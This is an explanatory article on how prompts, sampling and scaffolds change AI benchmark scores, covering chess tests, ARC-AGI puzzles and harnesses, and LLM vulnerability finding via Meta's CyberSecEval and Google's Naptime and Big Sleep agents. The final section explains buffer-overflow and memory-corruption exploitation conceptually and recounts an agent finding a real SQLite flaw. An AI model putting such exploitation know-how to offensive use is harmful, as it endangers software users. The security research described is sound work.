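In August 2025, Google's data-science platform Kaggle held an exhibition chess tournament for eight general-purpose models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Opus. OpenAI's o3 won. Chessdom reports that the models received only text and had no tools, and that nothing checked their moves for them. Google's later update, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, ranked two of the company's own models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, at the top. The ranking compares language models only with each other, so it doesn't show how well any of them would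 play against people.

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 50 models against weaker and better-understood opponents. A model could view the board, get a list of the legal moves, or make a move. Each model first played 30 games against a program that moved at random. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, won 45 percent of these games on average, compared with 0.7 percent for the others. Against a chess engine, o3 at its low reasoning setting earned a rating of 758 on Chess.com's scale, slightly above the average player there. That rating isn't comparable with Acher's 1750, because the opponents, rating scales and prompts were different.

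GPT-4o won only 3 percent of its games against the random player and drew 90 percent, usually by reaching the limit of 100 moves. This was a slightly later version of the model that Dynomight had gotten to beat gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. *LLM CHESS* doesn't show models the earlier moves of the game, so GPT-4o couldn't repeat them. Its score probably understates how well it can play with a record of the game, though nobody seems to have tested that version with and without one.

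Kolasani and colleagues did vary the setup for two reasoning models, again with 30 games against the random player in each case. The scores are percentages of the available points:

| Setup | Grok 3 Mini (low) | o4-mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board and legal moves already in the prompt | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Board as a one-line code (FEN) | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| No list of legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |
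| Earlier moves added | 75.0 | 76.7 |

With so few games, differences of a few points mean little, but o4-mini's rise from 73 to 97 is unlikely to be luck. It came from no longer requiring the model to ask for information, which is not a chess skill. Removing the list of legal moves had opposite effects on two models, lowering Grok 3 Mini's score by 25 points and raising o4-mini's by 13.

Formatting errors can still be mistaken for ignorance of the rules. In *ChessArena*, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran over 800 games with 13 models, none of which beat Maia-1100, an engine that plays at the level of a human amateur. In one setup, o3 had no list of legal moves and gave a legal move only 47 percent of the time. But just 1.6 percent of its answers were illegal moves, and the grader couldn't read the other 51 percent. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using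 chess* (2026) counts unreadable answers as illegal moves. They made up 14.4 percent of Claude Opus's answers, compared with 0.07 percent for GPT-5 at moderate reasoning effort.

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent test of prompts in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. They used six automatic methods to search for better prompts for eight models, starting from a one-sentence instruction, and tested the prompts on 559 puzzles. Four models improved significantly with at least one method. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, from 26.3 to 33.9 percent, with a short prompt made up mostly of examples. GPT-5.6 Luna never beat its starting score of 31.7 percent, and one method lowered it to 23.2 percent.

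Some of the low scores also reflect how little the models wrote. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 14.5 percent with replies that averaged 13 tokens, about enough to state a move. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which the researchers used to write the new prompts, averaged 944 tokens and scored 55.4 percent. These are different models, so the gap can't all be due to the extra writing, but DeepSeek's score is weak evidence of what it could do if it reasoned first.

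Lesort and colleagues also had some of the models play up to ten moves against Stockfish from the starting position and common openings. Gemini 3.5 Flash's moves were on average only 0.18 of a pawn worse than Stockfish's choices, and it was never checkmated in 30 games. Qwen3.8 27B was checkmated in 14 of 30, even though it made no illegal moves. The improved puzzle prompts didn't significantly raise the average quality of moves in these games for any of the three models tested. However, the prompt search changed only the instructions and examples. Every prompt still gave the current position and a list of legal moves, but not the game record, which had made a large difference to OpenAI's earlier models.

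## Can language models solve ARC puzzles?

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to test whether a machine can work out an unfamiliar rule. GPT-4o solved 5 percent of the puzzles when testers asked it directly for the answers. It solved 43 percent of the same set when it wrote thousands of short programs for each puzzle and an ordinary computer checked them. People still disagree about how much of that improvement to credit to the model.

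### The puzzles and the first scores

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which one rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The numbers 0 to 9 stand for colors. This invented puzzle is much smaller than most real ones:

```
             Input      Output

Example 1    0 0 0      0 0 0
             1 2 0      0 2 1
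             0 0 0      0 0 0

Example 2    3 0 0      0 0 3
             0 0 0      0 0 0
             0 4 0      0 4 0

Test         5 0 0        ?
             0 6 0
             7 7 0
```

The rule is to flip the grid left to right, so the answer is 0 0 5 in the top row, 0 6 0 in the middle and 0 7 7 at the bottom. Rotating the grid 180 degrees would also explain the first example, but not the second.

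ARC grids can be as large as 30 by 30, every puzzle has its own rule, and the solver gets two attempts at each test grid. People find the puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two testers scored 97 and 98 percent on the original private set.

The benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, has three evaluation sets, and much of the confusion about scores comes from mixing them up:

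- The *public* set has 400 puzzles that anyone can download. Solutions to them are on GitHub, so a model may have seen them in training.
- The *semi-private* set has 100 unpublished puzzles. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark's competitions, uses them to test commercial models, which means that the companies' servers receive the puzzles.
- The *private* set has another 100, which ARC Prize keeps for programs that run without internet access.

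ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* warns that the public set seems to be easier than the private one.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists early scores of 0 for GPT-3, near 0 for GPT-4 and 5 percent for GPT-4o, and takes them as a sign that such models can't adapt to anything new. These scores come from two puzzle sets. GPT-3 scored 0 on the public set, while GPT-4o scored 5 percent on the semi-private set and 9 percent on the public one. In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, GPT-4 solved 13 of 50 especially simple ARC puzzles from text alone.

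### How Greenblatt used GPT-4o

In June 2024, about a week after the launch of a million-dollar competition for ARC, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research reported about 50 percent with GPT-4o. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes his method in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. For each puzzle, it worked like this:

1. The prompt gave GPT-4o every grid as an image and in several text forms, and also spelled out the differences between grids.
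2. It included several handwritten examples of step-by-step reasoning. It told the model to reason about the rule first, then about how to program it, and only then to write Python. The whole prompt came to about 30,000 tokens.
3. GPT-4o answered this prompt about 5,000 times, writing a program each time.
4. A computer ran the programs on the puzzle's own examples, where the right outputs are known.
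5. The system picked the 12 most promising programs, showed GPT-4o where their outputs differed from the right ones, and asked it to fix them. This produced another 3,000 programs.
6. The programs that got all the examples right voted on the test grid, and the system submitted three guesses.

In the invented puzzle, the Python expression `[row[::-1] for row in grid]` reverses each row and gets both examples right. A program that also reverses the order of the rows, rotating the grid 180 degrees, passes the first example but gets four of the nine cells wrong in the second. The system could then show GPT-4o those four cells and ask for a correction.

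The method chooses a program by checking it against the examples printed in the puzzle, so it doesn't use the answer key. This makes its score fairer than the best-of-100 score for Codex-S, which depended on the grader's own tests.

Greenblatt ran the method on 100 randomly chosen public puzzles and scored 50 percent, with a standard error of 5 points. He also scored 71 percent on 100 of the easier training puzzles. An early announcement compared his result with the previous record of 34 percent, but the leader of the team that held that record pointed out that it was for the private set. Greenblatt's system couldn't run on the private set because it needed internet access and more than the 12 hours allowed. ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 1* said that only private-set scores were official, but announced a second leaderboard for systems like his.

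For that leaderboard, ARC Prize verified 42 percent on the public set and 43 percent on the semi-private set. The semi-private score is more convincing because memorized public solutions can't explain it, and it is the right one to compare with GPT-4o's 5 percent. The drop from 50 to 42 percent on public puzzles has several possible causes, including that the original 100 puzzles may have been easier by chance and that fewer programs were used.

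### What more samples bought

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) attributes the 43 percent to 2,048 programs per puzzle. That many tries can turn a very unreliable ability into a fairly reliable one. If each program has a 0.1 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 2,048 is right is

1 − 0.999^2048 ≈ 0.87

or about 87 percent, by the formula for pass@k. If the chance per program is only 0.01 percent, the same number of tries succeeds about 19 percent of the time.

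Greenblatt found that accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of programs doubled. Chollet and colleagues estimate that a method like his would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85 percent. Going from 2,048 programs to 100 million takes between 15 and 16 doublings, so their estimate implies a gain of a little under 3 points per doubling. At that rate, cutting the number of programs from 8,000 to 2,048 would lower accuracy by about 5 points, much of the gap between Greenblatt's 50 percent and the 42 percent that ARC Prize verified.

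Chollet and colleagues conclude that a score for this kind of method is now meaningful only alongside the budget used to achieve it.

### Does the credit belong to the model or the search?

ARC Prize compares Greenblatt's method to brute force, where a computer tries one program after another until one works. Its article on o1 points out that brute-force searches produce similar curves, that brute force can solve at least half of ARC-AGI-1 without AI, and that people don't solve the puzzles by generating thousands of candidates. Mitchell objects that the method violates the spirit of ARC. She compares it to chess engines, which search huge numbers of positions, while a good human player understands the position and looks at only a few. She isn't sure that the method does any abstraction.

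Greenblatt argues that the model supplies the useful programs, because the checker can only reject bad ones.

The curve could have this shape whether the programs come from a language model or from a blind search. Suppose that some puzzles need about 10 programs before one works, others 100 and others 1,000, with equal numbers of puzzles at each level. Then every tenfold increase in samples solves about the same number of new puzzles with either method. The curve shows only that the puzzles vary a lot in difficulty.

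The number of samples is more informative, because it was too small for GPT-4o to have succeeded by picking programs anything like randomly. GPT-4o found a working program for about four in ten semi-private puzzles. If a puzzle needs a program of eight steps, with 50 choices at each step, there are about 39 trillion possible programs. If only one of them works, 2,048 random picks have about a 1 in 19 billion chance of including it. This estimate is too pessimistic in that many different programs can solve the same puzzle, but Python offers far more than 50 choices at each step.

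The brute-force programs that succeed at ARC avoid this problem by searching through combinations of grid operations that people chose for puzzles of this kind. One of them, icecuber, won the first ARC competition in 2020. It scored 39 percent on the public set and 17 percent on the semi-private set, compared with 42 and 43 percent for Greenblatt's system. Chollet and colleagues report better results for brute force on the private set, with 40 percent for the best single entry and 49 percent for all the 2020 entries combined. Brute force can therefore solve many of the puzzles, but it needs a specialized language, whereas GPT-4o wrote ordinary Python.

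Greenblatt seems to be right about where the programs came from. But a person needs only two attempts, while GPT-4o may need a thousand and a way to tell which one worked, which most real tasks don't provide. The 5 percent fairly measures how often GPT-4o solves a puzzle when it has to answer directly, but it was a mistake to conclude from it that the model couldn't find the rules.

### Was the problem reading the grid?

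A language model receives a grid as a line of text, so two cells that touch vertically can be 60 tokens apart. *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* argues that this was the main obstacle. Models before OpenAI's o3 did well on the smallest puzzles but struggled when the example grids had more than 512 cells in total, and most puzzles have around 1,000. People did not find puzzles with larger grids any harder. In earlier work, models such as GPT-4 scored up to twice as high when they could try each puzzle both row by row and column by column.

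The article also describes an experiment with o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model. The experiment used 39 puzzles that o1-mini had solved on the first try, enlarged by doubling every row and column, which leaves the rule almost unchanged. The model solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. Some of the failures may have been errors in writing out the answer, because the answers were four times as long and a single slip makes an answer wrong. According to the article, even o3 sometimes had the right idea but skipped a row.

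Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, found a similar problem when models looked at pictures. They had a model describe each image separately, so that the descriptions couldn't give away the rule connecting them. Models did better with the images and these descriptions than with the images alone. When a strong model wrote the descriptions and a weaker one did the reasoning, the pair did almost as well as the strong model working alone. After reading the models' reasoning, the researchers attributed about 80 percent of the failures to misreading the images. They used three other sets of visual puzzles, so the 80 percent figure may not apply to ARC-AGI.

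Most of Greenblatt's gain seems to have needed repeated attempts and checking as well as programs. A Python program moves cells exactly, so the model has to express the rule but doesn't have to copy up to 900 digits. If reading and copying were the main problem, writing programs should help even without thousands of samples. But Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, report that GPT-4.1 solved only 8 percent of the public puzzles by writing programs without a search, and Claude Sonnet 4 about 21 percent. Both models are newer than GPT-4o, which solved 42 percent with Greenblatt's search. Misreading the grid probably still explains many individual failures.

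### Berman's system and SOAR

Jeremy Berman, a startup founder, built on Greenblatt's work later in 2024 and described the result in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*. His system had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write programs, then ranked them by how many example grids they got completely right, with ties broken by the number of correct cells. It put the best programs into new prompts to get improved versions, for up to four generations and 500 programs.

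Ranking alone could discard useful ideas. If thirty programs solve only the first two examples and another solves only the third, the top ten will all fail the third. Some of Berman's prompts therefore combined several programs, chosen so that each example was solved by at least one of them where possible.

ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* confirmed a score of 53.6 percent on the semi-private set, where the model had scored 14 percent without help. The table puts the main results for 2024 together, with all scores in percent:

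| System | Public set | Semi-private set |
|---|---|---|
| icecuber (brute force, no language model) | 39 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-4o with Greenblatt's search | 42 | 43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct answer | 21 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Berman's search | 58.5 | 53.6 |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | 82.8 | 75.7 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 91.5 | 87.5 |

Both searches added nearly 40 points on the semi-private set. Berman's scored higher with about a quarter as many programs, but it also started with a better model. Part of his gain may come from a model update, because he used the latest version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while ARC Prize had published the 14 percent baseline by September 2024.

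Berman tested whether generations helped on 60 training puzzles, using 200 model calls per puzzle. A single batch solved 42 puzzles, and four smaller generations solved 45. That difference could easily be luck, so most of the benefit seems to come from sampling and checking, with revision adding a little. He also found that rewording the instructions to reason made no real difference. The choice of worked example mattered more, and one example worked better than two or three.

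Pourcel and colleagues' system, SOAR, provides more direct evidence in the dispute over credit because it keeps the search the same and changes the model. Without the search, the open models they used solved 1 to 2 percent of the public puzzles. With 3,000 new programs and 3,000 revisions per puzzle, the models solved 14 to 26 percent, depending on the model. GPT-4o had done much better with fewer programs, although its prompt was also different.

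The researchers then trained the models on their own attempts, including the failures. A program that rotates a grid 180 degrees fails the flipping puzzle but correctly solves a different one, so they relabeled it as a solution to that puzzle and used it as a training example. Four rounds of this raised the scores by another 10 to 19 points. Practice on the test puzzles, without their answers, added another 3 to 5 points, and the best score was 52 percent.

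Only the first step, from 1 or 2 percent to between 14 and 26 percent, shows that the direct scores were too low, because the later steps changed the model's weights. But those steps are good evidence for Greenblatt's view, since better weights wouldn't have helped so much if the search were responsible for most of the success.

Most of the improvement with OpenAI's o3 also came from the model itself. Earlier in 2024, Chollet had said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he doubted a language model would reach 80 percent within a year, and that how it got there would matter if it did. In December, a preview of o3 scored 75.7 percent on the semi-private set with 6 samples per puzzle. ARC Prize notes that OpenAI had trained it on three quarters of the public training puzzles. With 1,024 samples it scored 87.5 percent, so about 12 points came from the extra samples, which raised the cost per puzzle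 from $26 to $4,560.

### Refinement on ARC-AGI-2

In 2025 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder puzzles. Scores fell sharply, and people again built scaffolds to raise them. *ARC Prize 2025*, by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), calls the common pattern a *refinement loop*, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it, and uses the result to improve it.

Berman's next system evolved instructions in plain English instead of Python, and a model then carried them out. With xAI's Grok 4, it scored 79.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). A system by E. Pang, which saved useful functions from one puzzle for use in others, scored 77.1 and 26.0 percent. Each result reflects both a newer model and a newer scaffold, so the scores alone don't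 show how much either contributed.

Chollet and colleagues verified that a system by the company Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 percent. The model's weights stayed the same, so the 23-point gain came from the scaffold, the software Poetiq built around the model. The cost per puzzle rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31.

The next model soon made most of this unnecessary. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2 percent in December 2025, at $15.72 per puzzle and without Poetiq's system. Someone who saw only the two scores, both about 54 percent, might think the two models were equally good. Chollet and colleagues expect companies to build general refinement methods into their own products, which will make it harder for outsiders to distinguish the model from the scaffold. They also say that refinement works only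 if the underlying model knows enough about the subject, which is closer to Greenblatt's position than the comparison with brute force was.

### The two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A model has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people, so using more actions to finish a game lowers the score. People can complete every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent.

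In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled by the 7.8 percent that its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored. After reading records of the model's attempts, its researchers blamed the scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems:

- The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.
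- Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages, and the model lost its early observations too.

OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used *compaction*, which summarizes a long history and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but it uses the same two settings in its own products, and neither gives the model information about the games.

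ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in both ways when it launched in September 2026. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (percent) | Provider Adapter (percent) | Gain (points) | Standard cost (thousands of dollars) | Provider Adapter cost (thousands of dollars) |
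|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | 50 | 23 |

The famous scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent come from two different effort settings. With the effort setting held the same, the Provider Adapter raised scores by between 36 and 81 points. Greenblatt and Poetiq had used much more computing to get their gains, but the Provider Adapter lowered the cost every time because the model no longer had to repeat its work.

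ARC Prize says the Standard score shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter score shows how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. It also thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness. One argument for keeping that harness is that nobody outside OpenAI can read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter harness preserves. But 62.7 percent understates what Astra can do. Human players remember what they were thinking from one move to the next, and it is hard to see why a test of learning should take that away from a model.

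The Provider Adapter also gives less help than some other scaffolds. ARC Prize tested Astra in one called PRO-LONG, which let it run code, and Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planners. Human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2 percent to clearing every level when it used a scaffold from Nvidia.

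Many news stories, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. Astra's score came from a new harness, so the comparison overstates how much the model itself improved. Under the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large gain. ARC Prize has decided to keep publishing both kinds of score, labeled, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now lists both.

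## Could the models of 2024 find software vulnerabilities?

The best models of 2024 could find vulnerabilities in small test programs, and before the end of the year one had found an unknown flaw in widely used software. In April, Meta had reported that GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, scored only 0.05 out of 1 on Meta's tests of one common kind of flaw. Researchers at Google then got 1.00 from the same model on the same tests and announced an improvement of "up to 20x". Most of that improvement was real, but the number 20 depends heavily on which scores one compares. On a second group of tests, part of the improvement came from a mistake in the tests.

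### What Meta asked the models to do

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its developers didn't intend, and an *exploit* is an input that takes advantage of one. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could exploit flaws in programs of about 100 lines, similar to the puzzles in capture-the-flag hacking contests. Software generated most of the programs at random, so models couldn't have memorized them. It also produced a working solution for each one, which guaranteed that it could be solved.

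Google's researchers later reran two groups of these tests:

- **Buffer overflow.** A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for data, such as a user's input. If the program copies in more than the buffer can hold, the excess overwrites whatever comes next in memory. In these tests, a number came next. A model got 0.5 for changing the number and 1.0 for changing it to a value within a given range.
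- **Advanced memory corruption.** The model had to crash a program through one of several kinds of memory error. It got 1 for succeeding and 0 for failing.

The prompt contained a program's entire source file. The model had to reply in JSON, a structured data format, with a single field, "answer", that held its input for the program. It couldn't write out any reasoning, and without tools it couldn't see what its input did. Answer-only prompts had already made earlier models look unable to do some BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

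Most models scored 0 on the buffer overflow tests. Most also scored 0 on the tests of SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command, though GPT-4 Turbo scored 20 percent. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". They expected models to get better at exploitation as their coding improved, and they intended the tests to warn of a breakthrough.

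### How Naptime worked

Glazunov and Brand (2024) work at Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities. They thought Meta's format made the tasks unrealistically difficult, because a human researcher forms an idea, tries it, looks at the result and tries again. They warned that a test that didn't let a model work this way could miss the breakthrough it was supposed to detect.

Since mid-2023 they had been building an agent called Naptime, named for the naps they hoped to take while it did their work. They based it on five principles:

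| Principle | In Naptime | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Space for reasoning | The model explains its thinking as it goes | Later steps can build on earlier conclusions |
| Interactive environment | The model runs the program and sees what happens | It can correct a near miss |
| Specialised tools | The model can run calculations and inspect memory | It doesn't have to guess at exact values |
| Perfect verification | Software checks whether an input really works | A plausible but wrong explanation earns nothing |
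| Sampling strategy | The model makes up to 20 independent runs | A new run can start from a different idea |

Glazunov and Brand praised Meta's tests for already following the fourth principle. They added the last one after finding that models were very inefficient at exploring several ideas within one run.

The agent had four tools. A code browser showed the source of any function and the places where the program used it. A Python tool did calculations and built inputs. A debugger ran the program on an input and could pause it to show what was in memory. The model used the fourth tool, the reporter, either to give up or to declare success, which triggered the automatic check. Each run could last up to 16 steps.

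One of their examples shows how much the second try matters. The program's input had to begin with two numbers, the second giving the length of the text that followed. Under Meta's prompt, GPT-4 answered with a row of letters that did not follow this layout. In Naptime, it read the program function by function and identified the flaw, but its first input, which would have been its final answer under Meta's rules, also had the wrong layout. The debugger returned the program's error message, GPT-4 worked out that it had left out a number, and its second input crashed the program.

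### Where the factor of 20 came from

Glazunov and Brand first reran Meta's prompt to check that they could reproduce the published results. They then let the models try it up to 20 times and counted the best result, as in pass@k. These are the buffer overflow scores, where "plain" means Meta's original prompt:

| Model | Meta's paper | 1 plain attempt | 20 plain attempts | 1 Naptime run | 10 Naptime runs | 20 Naptime runs |
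|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not tested | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | not tested | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The factor of 20 is GPT-4 Turbo's 1.00 divided by the 0.05 in Meta's paper. Meta had queried each model several times and averaged the scores, so its figure is for a single attempt, while GPT-4 Turbo had ten runs to reach 1.00. When both scores are for one attempt, GPT-4 Turbo went from 0.02 to 0.71, about 35 times as high. When both are for 20 attempts, it went from 0.20 to 1.00, five times as high. The ratio varies this much because the starting scores are close to zero, so the difference in points is more useful.

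GPT-4 Turbo gained 0.98 in total, from 0.02 to 1.00. The share due to the agent depends on which change comes first:

- If the extra attempts come first, they add 0.18 and the agent adds 0.80.
- If the agent comes first, it adds 0.69 and the extra runs add 0.29.

The agent's design therefore accounts for between 70 and 82 percent of the gain. Although the model can test several inputs in a single Naptime run, extra guesses alone don't explain this share, because 16 steps allow at most 16 inputs and 20 plain guesses had scored only 0.20.

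More guessing was unlikely to close the gap. For the half mark, an answer's length only had to fall within a particular four-byte range, so that the answer overflowed just far enough to change the number. The GPT models' answers varied a lot and sometimes had the right length by luck. The full mark also required a specific value. In one program that Bhatt and colleagues print, only 22 of the number's roughly 4.3 billion possible values would earn it.

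Every success in the repeated plain attempts earned only a half mark. A model that got a half mark on every task would average 0.50, which is where Glazunov and Brand expected repeated guessing to level off. GPT-4 Turbo's 0.20 corresponds to half marks on about 40 percent of the tasks, with none fully solved, whereas with Naptime it solved every task.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's plain answers varied much less, so it scored only 0.02 with 20 attempts. In Naptime, its score rose from 0.40 with one run to 0.96 with ten. Counting the best of several runs is fair here because running the program shows whether an input worked.

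### One added sentence

The two smaller models gained little from Naptime at first. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 in 20 Naptime runs and 0.19 in 20 plain attempts. Glazunov and Brand thought using the tools was part of the difficulty, since a model has to request the code, write valid Python, run the program and report the result without a serious mistake.

Another cause, much easier to fix, was that Meta's prompt omitted the fact that the model had to exploit a memory flaw. Naptime's prompt had omitted it too. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it to get a score of 1.0, Gemini 1.5 Flash's result in 20 runs rose from 0.26 to 0.72. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve similarly but gave no score.

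It is debatable whether the 0.72 is a better score on the same task. Bhatt and colleagues say that part of the challenge is working out that the buffer has to overflow, and the added sentence gives some of that away. But anyone using a model to look for vulnerabilities will tell it that is the goal. The higher score is probably the better guide to what Flash could do for a user, since the lower one mostly reflects its failure to identify the kind of problem it was given.

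### A mistake in the memory corruption tests

Glazunov and Brand also announced a rise from 0.24 to 0.76 on the advanced memory corruption tests. GPT-4 Turbo scored the 0.76, but Meta had given that model 0.16. The 0.24 was presumably the best score of any model in Meta's paper.

They made two repairs to these tests. The first was to add AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it misuses memory. Without it, a program can overwrite the wrong memory and carry on as if nothing had happened, so a good answer may earn nothing. The second repair removed an easy way to crash some of the programs. These are GPT-4 Turbo's scores before and after that second repair:

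| Setup | Easy crash present | Easy crash removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 plain attempt | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 1 plain attempt, with AddressSanitizer | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 20 plain attempts, with AddressSanitizer | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 1 Naptime run | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 20 Naptime runs | 0.76 | 0.55 |

Adding AddressSanitizer alone raised the single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32, with the same prompt and no agent. Meta's published 0.16 therefore understated what the model could do even in one blind guess.

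The easy crash inflated both the plain scores and Naptime's. Some of the generated programs contained a function that deliberately shut the program down if it met an unexpected character. A model could trigger this with almost any careless input, and the grader counted the shutdown as a success although it had nothing to do with memory. After Glazunov and Brand removed this shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's best result fell from 0.76 to 0.55, and its lead over 20 plain attempts shrank from 0.34 to 0.23. Gemini 1.5 Pro's best result fell only from 0.60 to 0.58, which put it slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo.

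On the repaired tests, neither extra attempts nor the Naptime agent helped much alone. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 with one plain attempt, 0.32 with 20 plain attempts, 0.32 with one Naptime run, and 0.55 with 20 Naptime runs. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with one Naptime run (0.22) than with one plain attempt (0.27). Most of the gain required both changes, so it can't be divided between sampling and agent design as it was for buffer overflow.

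GPT-4 Turbo's plain score was 0.32 after ten attempts and still 0.32 after twenty, probably because the attempts repeated the same few ideas. With Naptime, the model could follow different ideas in separate runs and test each one.

Even the Naptime scores probably understated what these models could do. Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored 0.60 with a limit of 16 steps on the tests that still had the easy crash. When Glazunov and Brand doubled the limit to 32, it reached 0.76 in 20 runs, apparently on the same tests. They hadn't searched systematically for the best settings.

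### Was Meta's conclusion wrong?

Meta's scores were much too low, but Naptime didn't refute Meta's prediction about attack and defense. Glazunov and Brand themselves wrote that these tools still needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference to a security researcher's daily work. Every test contains a bug, and the input always reaches the program in the same way, whereas much of real security research is deciding where in a large system to look and working out what an attacker could control there.

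They also overstated Meta's conclusion. They said Meta had found models incapable of doing vulnerability research with any effectiveness, but Bhatt and colleagues had written only that the models did poorly and were unlikely to disrupt the field as they stood. That prediction may well have been right in April 2024, but scores from a single blind answer were poor evidence for it.

Meta responded briefly that July in its next edition, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that Naptime had significantly improved performance, and gave this as a reason to keep publishing benchmarks. However, their own vulnerability tests again used toy programs, without tools or more complex agents, and they listed both as limitations. Meta's new Llama 3 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo by 23 percent on these tests. Wan and colleagues still concluded that language models offered no dramatic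 help with exploitation, and cited the models' "general weaknesses" in this area. Given Naptime's results, tests with that design could not support such a broad conclusion.

### Big Sleep

Naptime became Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind. In the autumn of 2024, the team tried it on SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google Project Zero (2024) describes the method as *variant analysis*, looking for flaws similar to ones that developers have already fixed. The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and the developers' notes on them, and asked it to find related problems that might remain.

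The agent found a probably exploitable flaw that let SQLite write to memory just before the start of a buffer. SQLite's developers fixed it the day they received the report in early October, before the flaw had reached an official release. The team believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

Big Sleep made this discovery with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.01 on buffer overflow with Meta's prompt. Google may have updated the model in between, but it was the same generation. The agent's work also depended on feedback that Meta's format didn't allow. Its first test failed because a required component wasn't installed, so the agent searched the code for a replacement. It explained the flaw clearly only after the program crashed; its earlier descriptions were vague. The flaw was only loosely related to the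 change the agent had started from.

SQLite already underwent *fuzzing*, the standard automatic method, which runs a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watches for crashes. That testing had missed the flaw, partly because one setup left out the relevant feature and another used an older version of the code. Big Sleep's team then ran a fuzzer with the feature switched on, and it still found nothing in 150 hours of processor time.

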